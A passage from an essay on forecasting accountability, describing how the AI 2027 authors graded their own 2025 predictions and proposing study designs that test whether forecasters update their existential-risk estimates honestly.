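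Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo did something similar with *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimate that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. Using individual predictions instead of category averages would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84% from the start, but they chose the less flattering figure and explained why. They calculated that if progress continued at that rate, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

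The kind of excuse Tetlock heard leaves an expert's other forecasts unchanged. But an expert who says that an unforeseeable shock ruined an otherwise sound prediction should at least give wider ranges next time, since such shocks evidently happen.

Researchers can build some of these checks into a study. They can ask for the new estimate before showing people their old forecasts, so that nobody aims for the number they once predicted. They can have an opponent approve the written reasons in advance, and ask outsiders who don't know the participants' views whether each explanation follows from those reasons. Recording conditional forecasts for questions that resolve within a year would also help. By 2030, researchers would know whether a group usually changes its estimates half as much as it predicts, or twice as much, and could interpret its answers on existential risk accordingly. The worried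 group's reaction to policy news in 2023 suggests that errors in both directions are possible.
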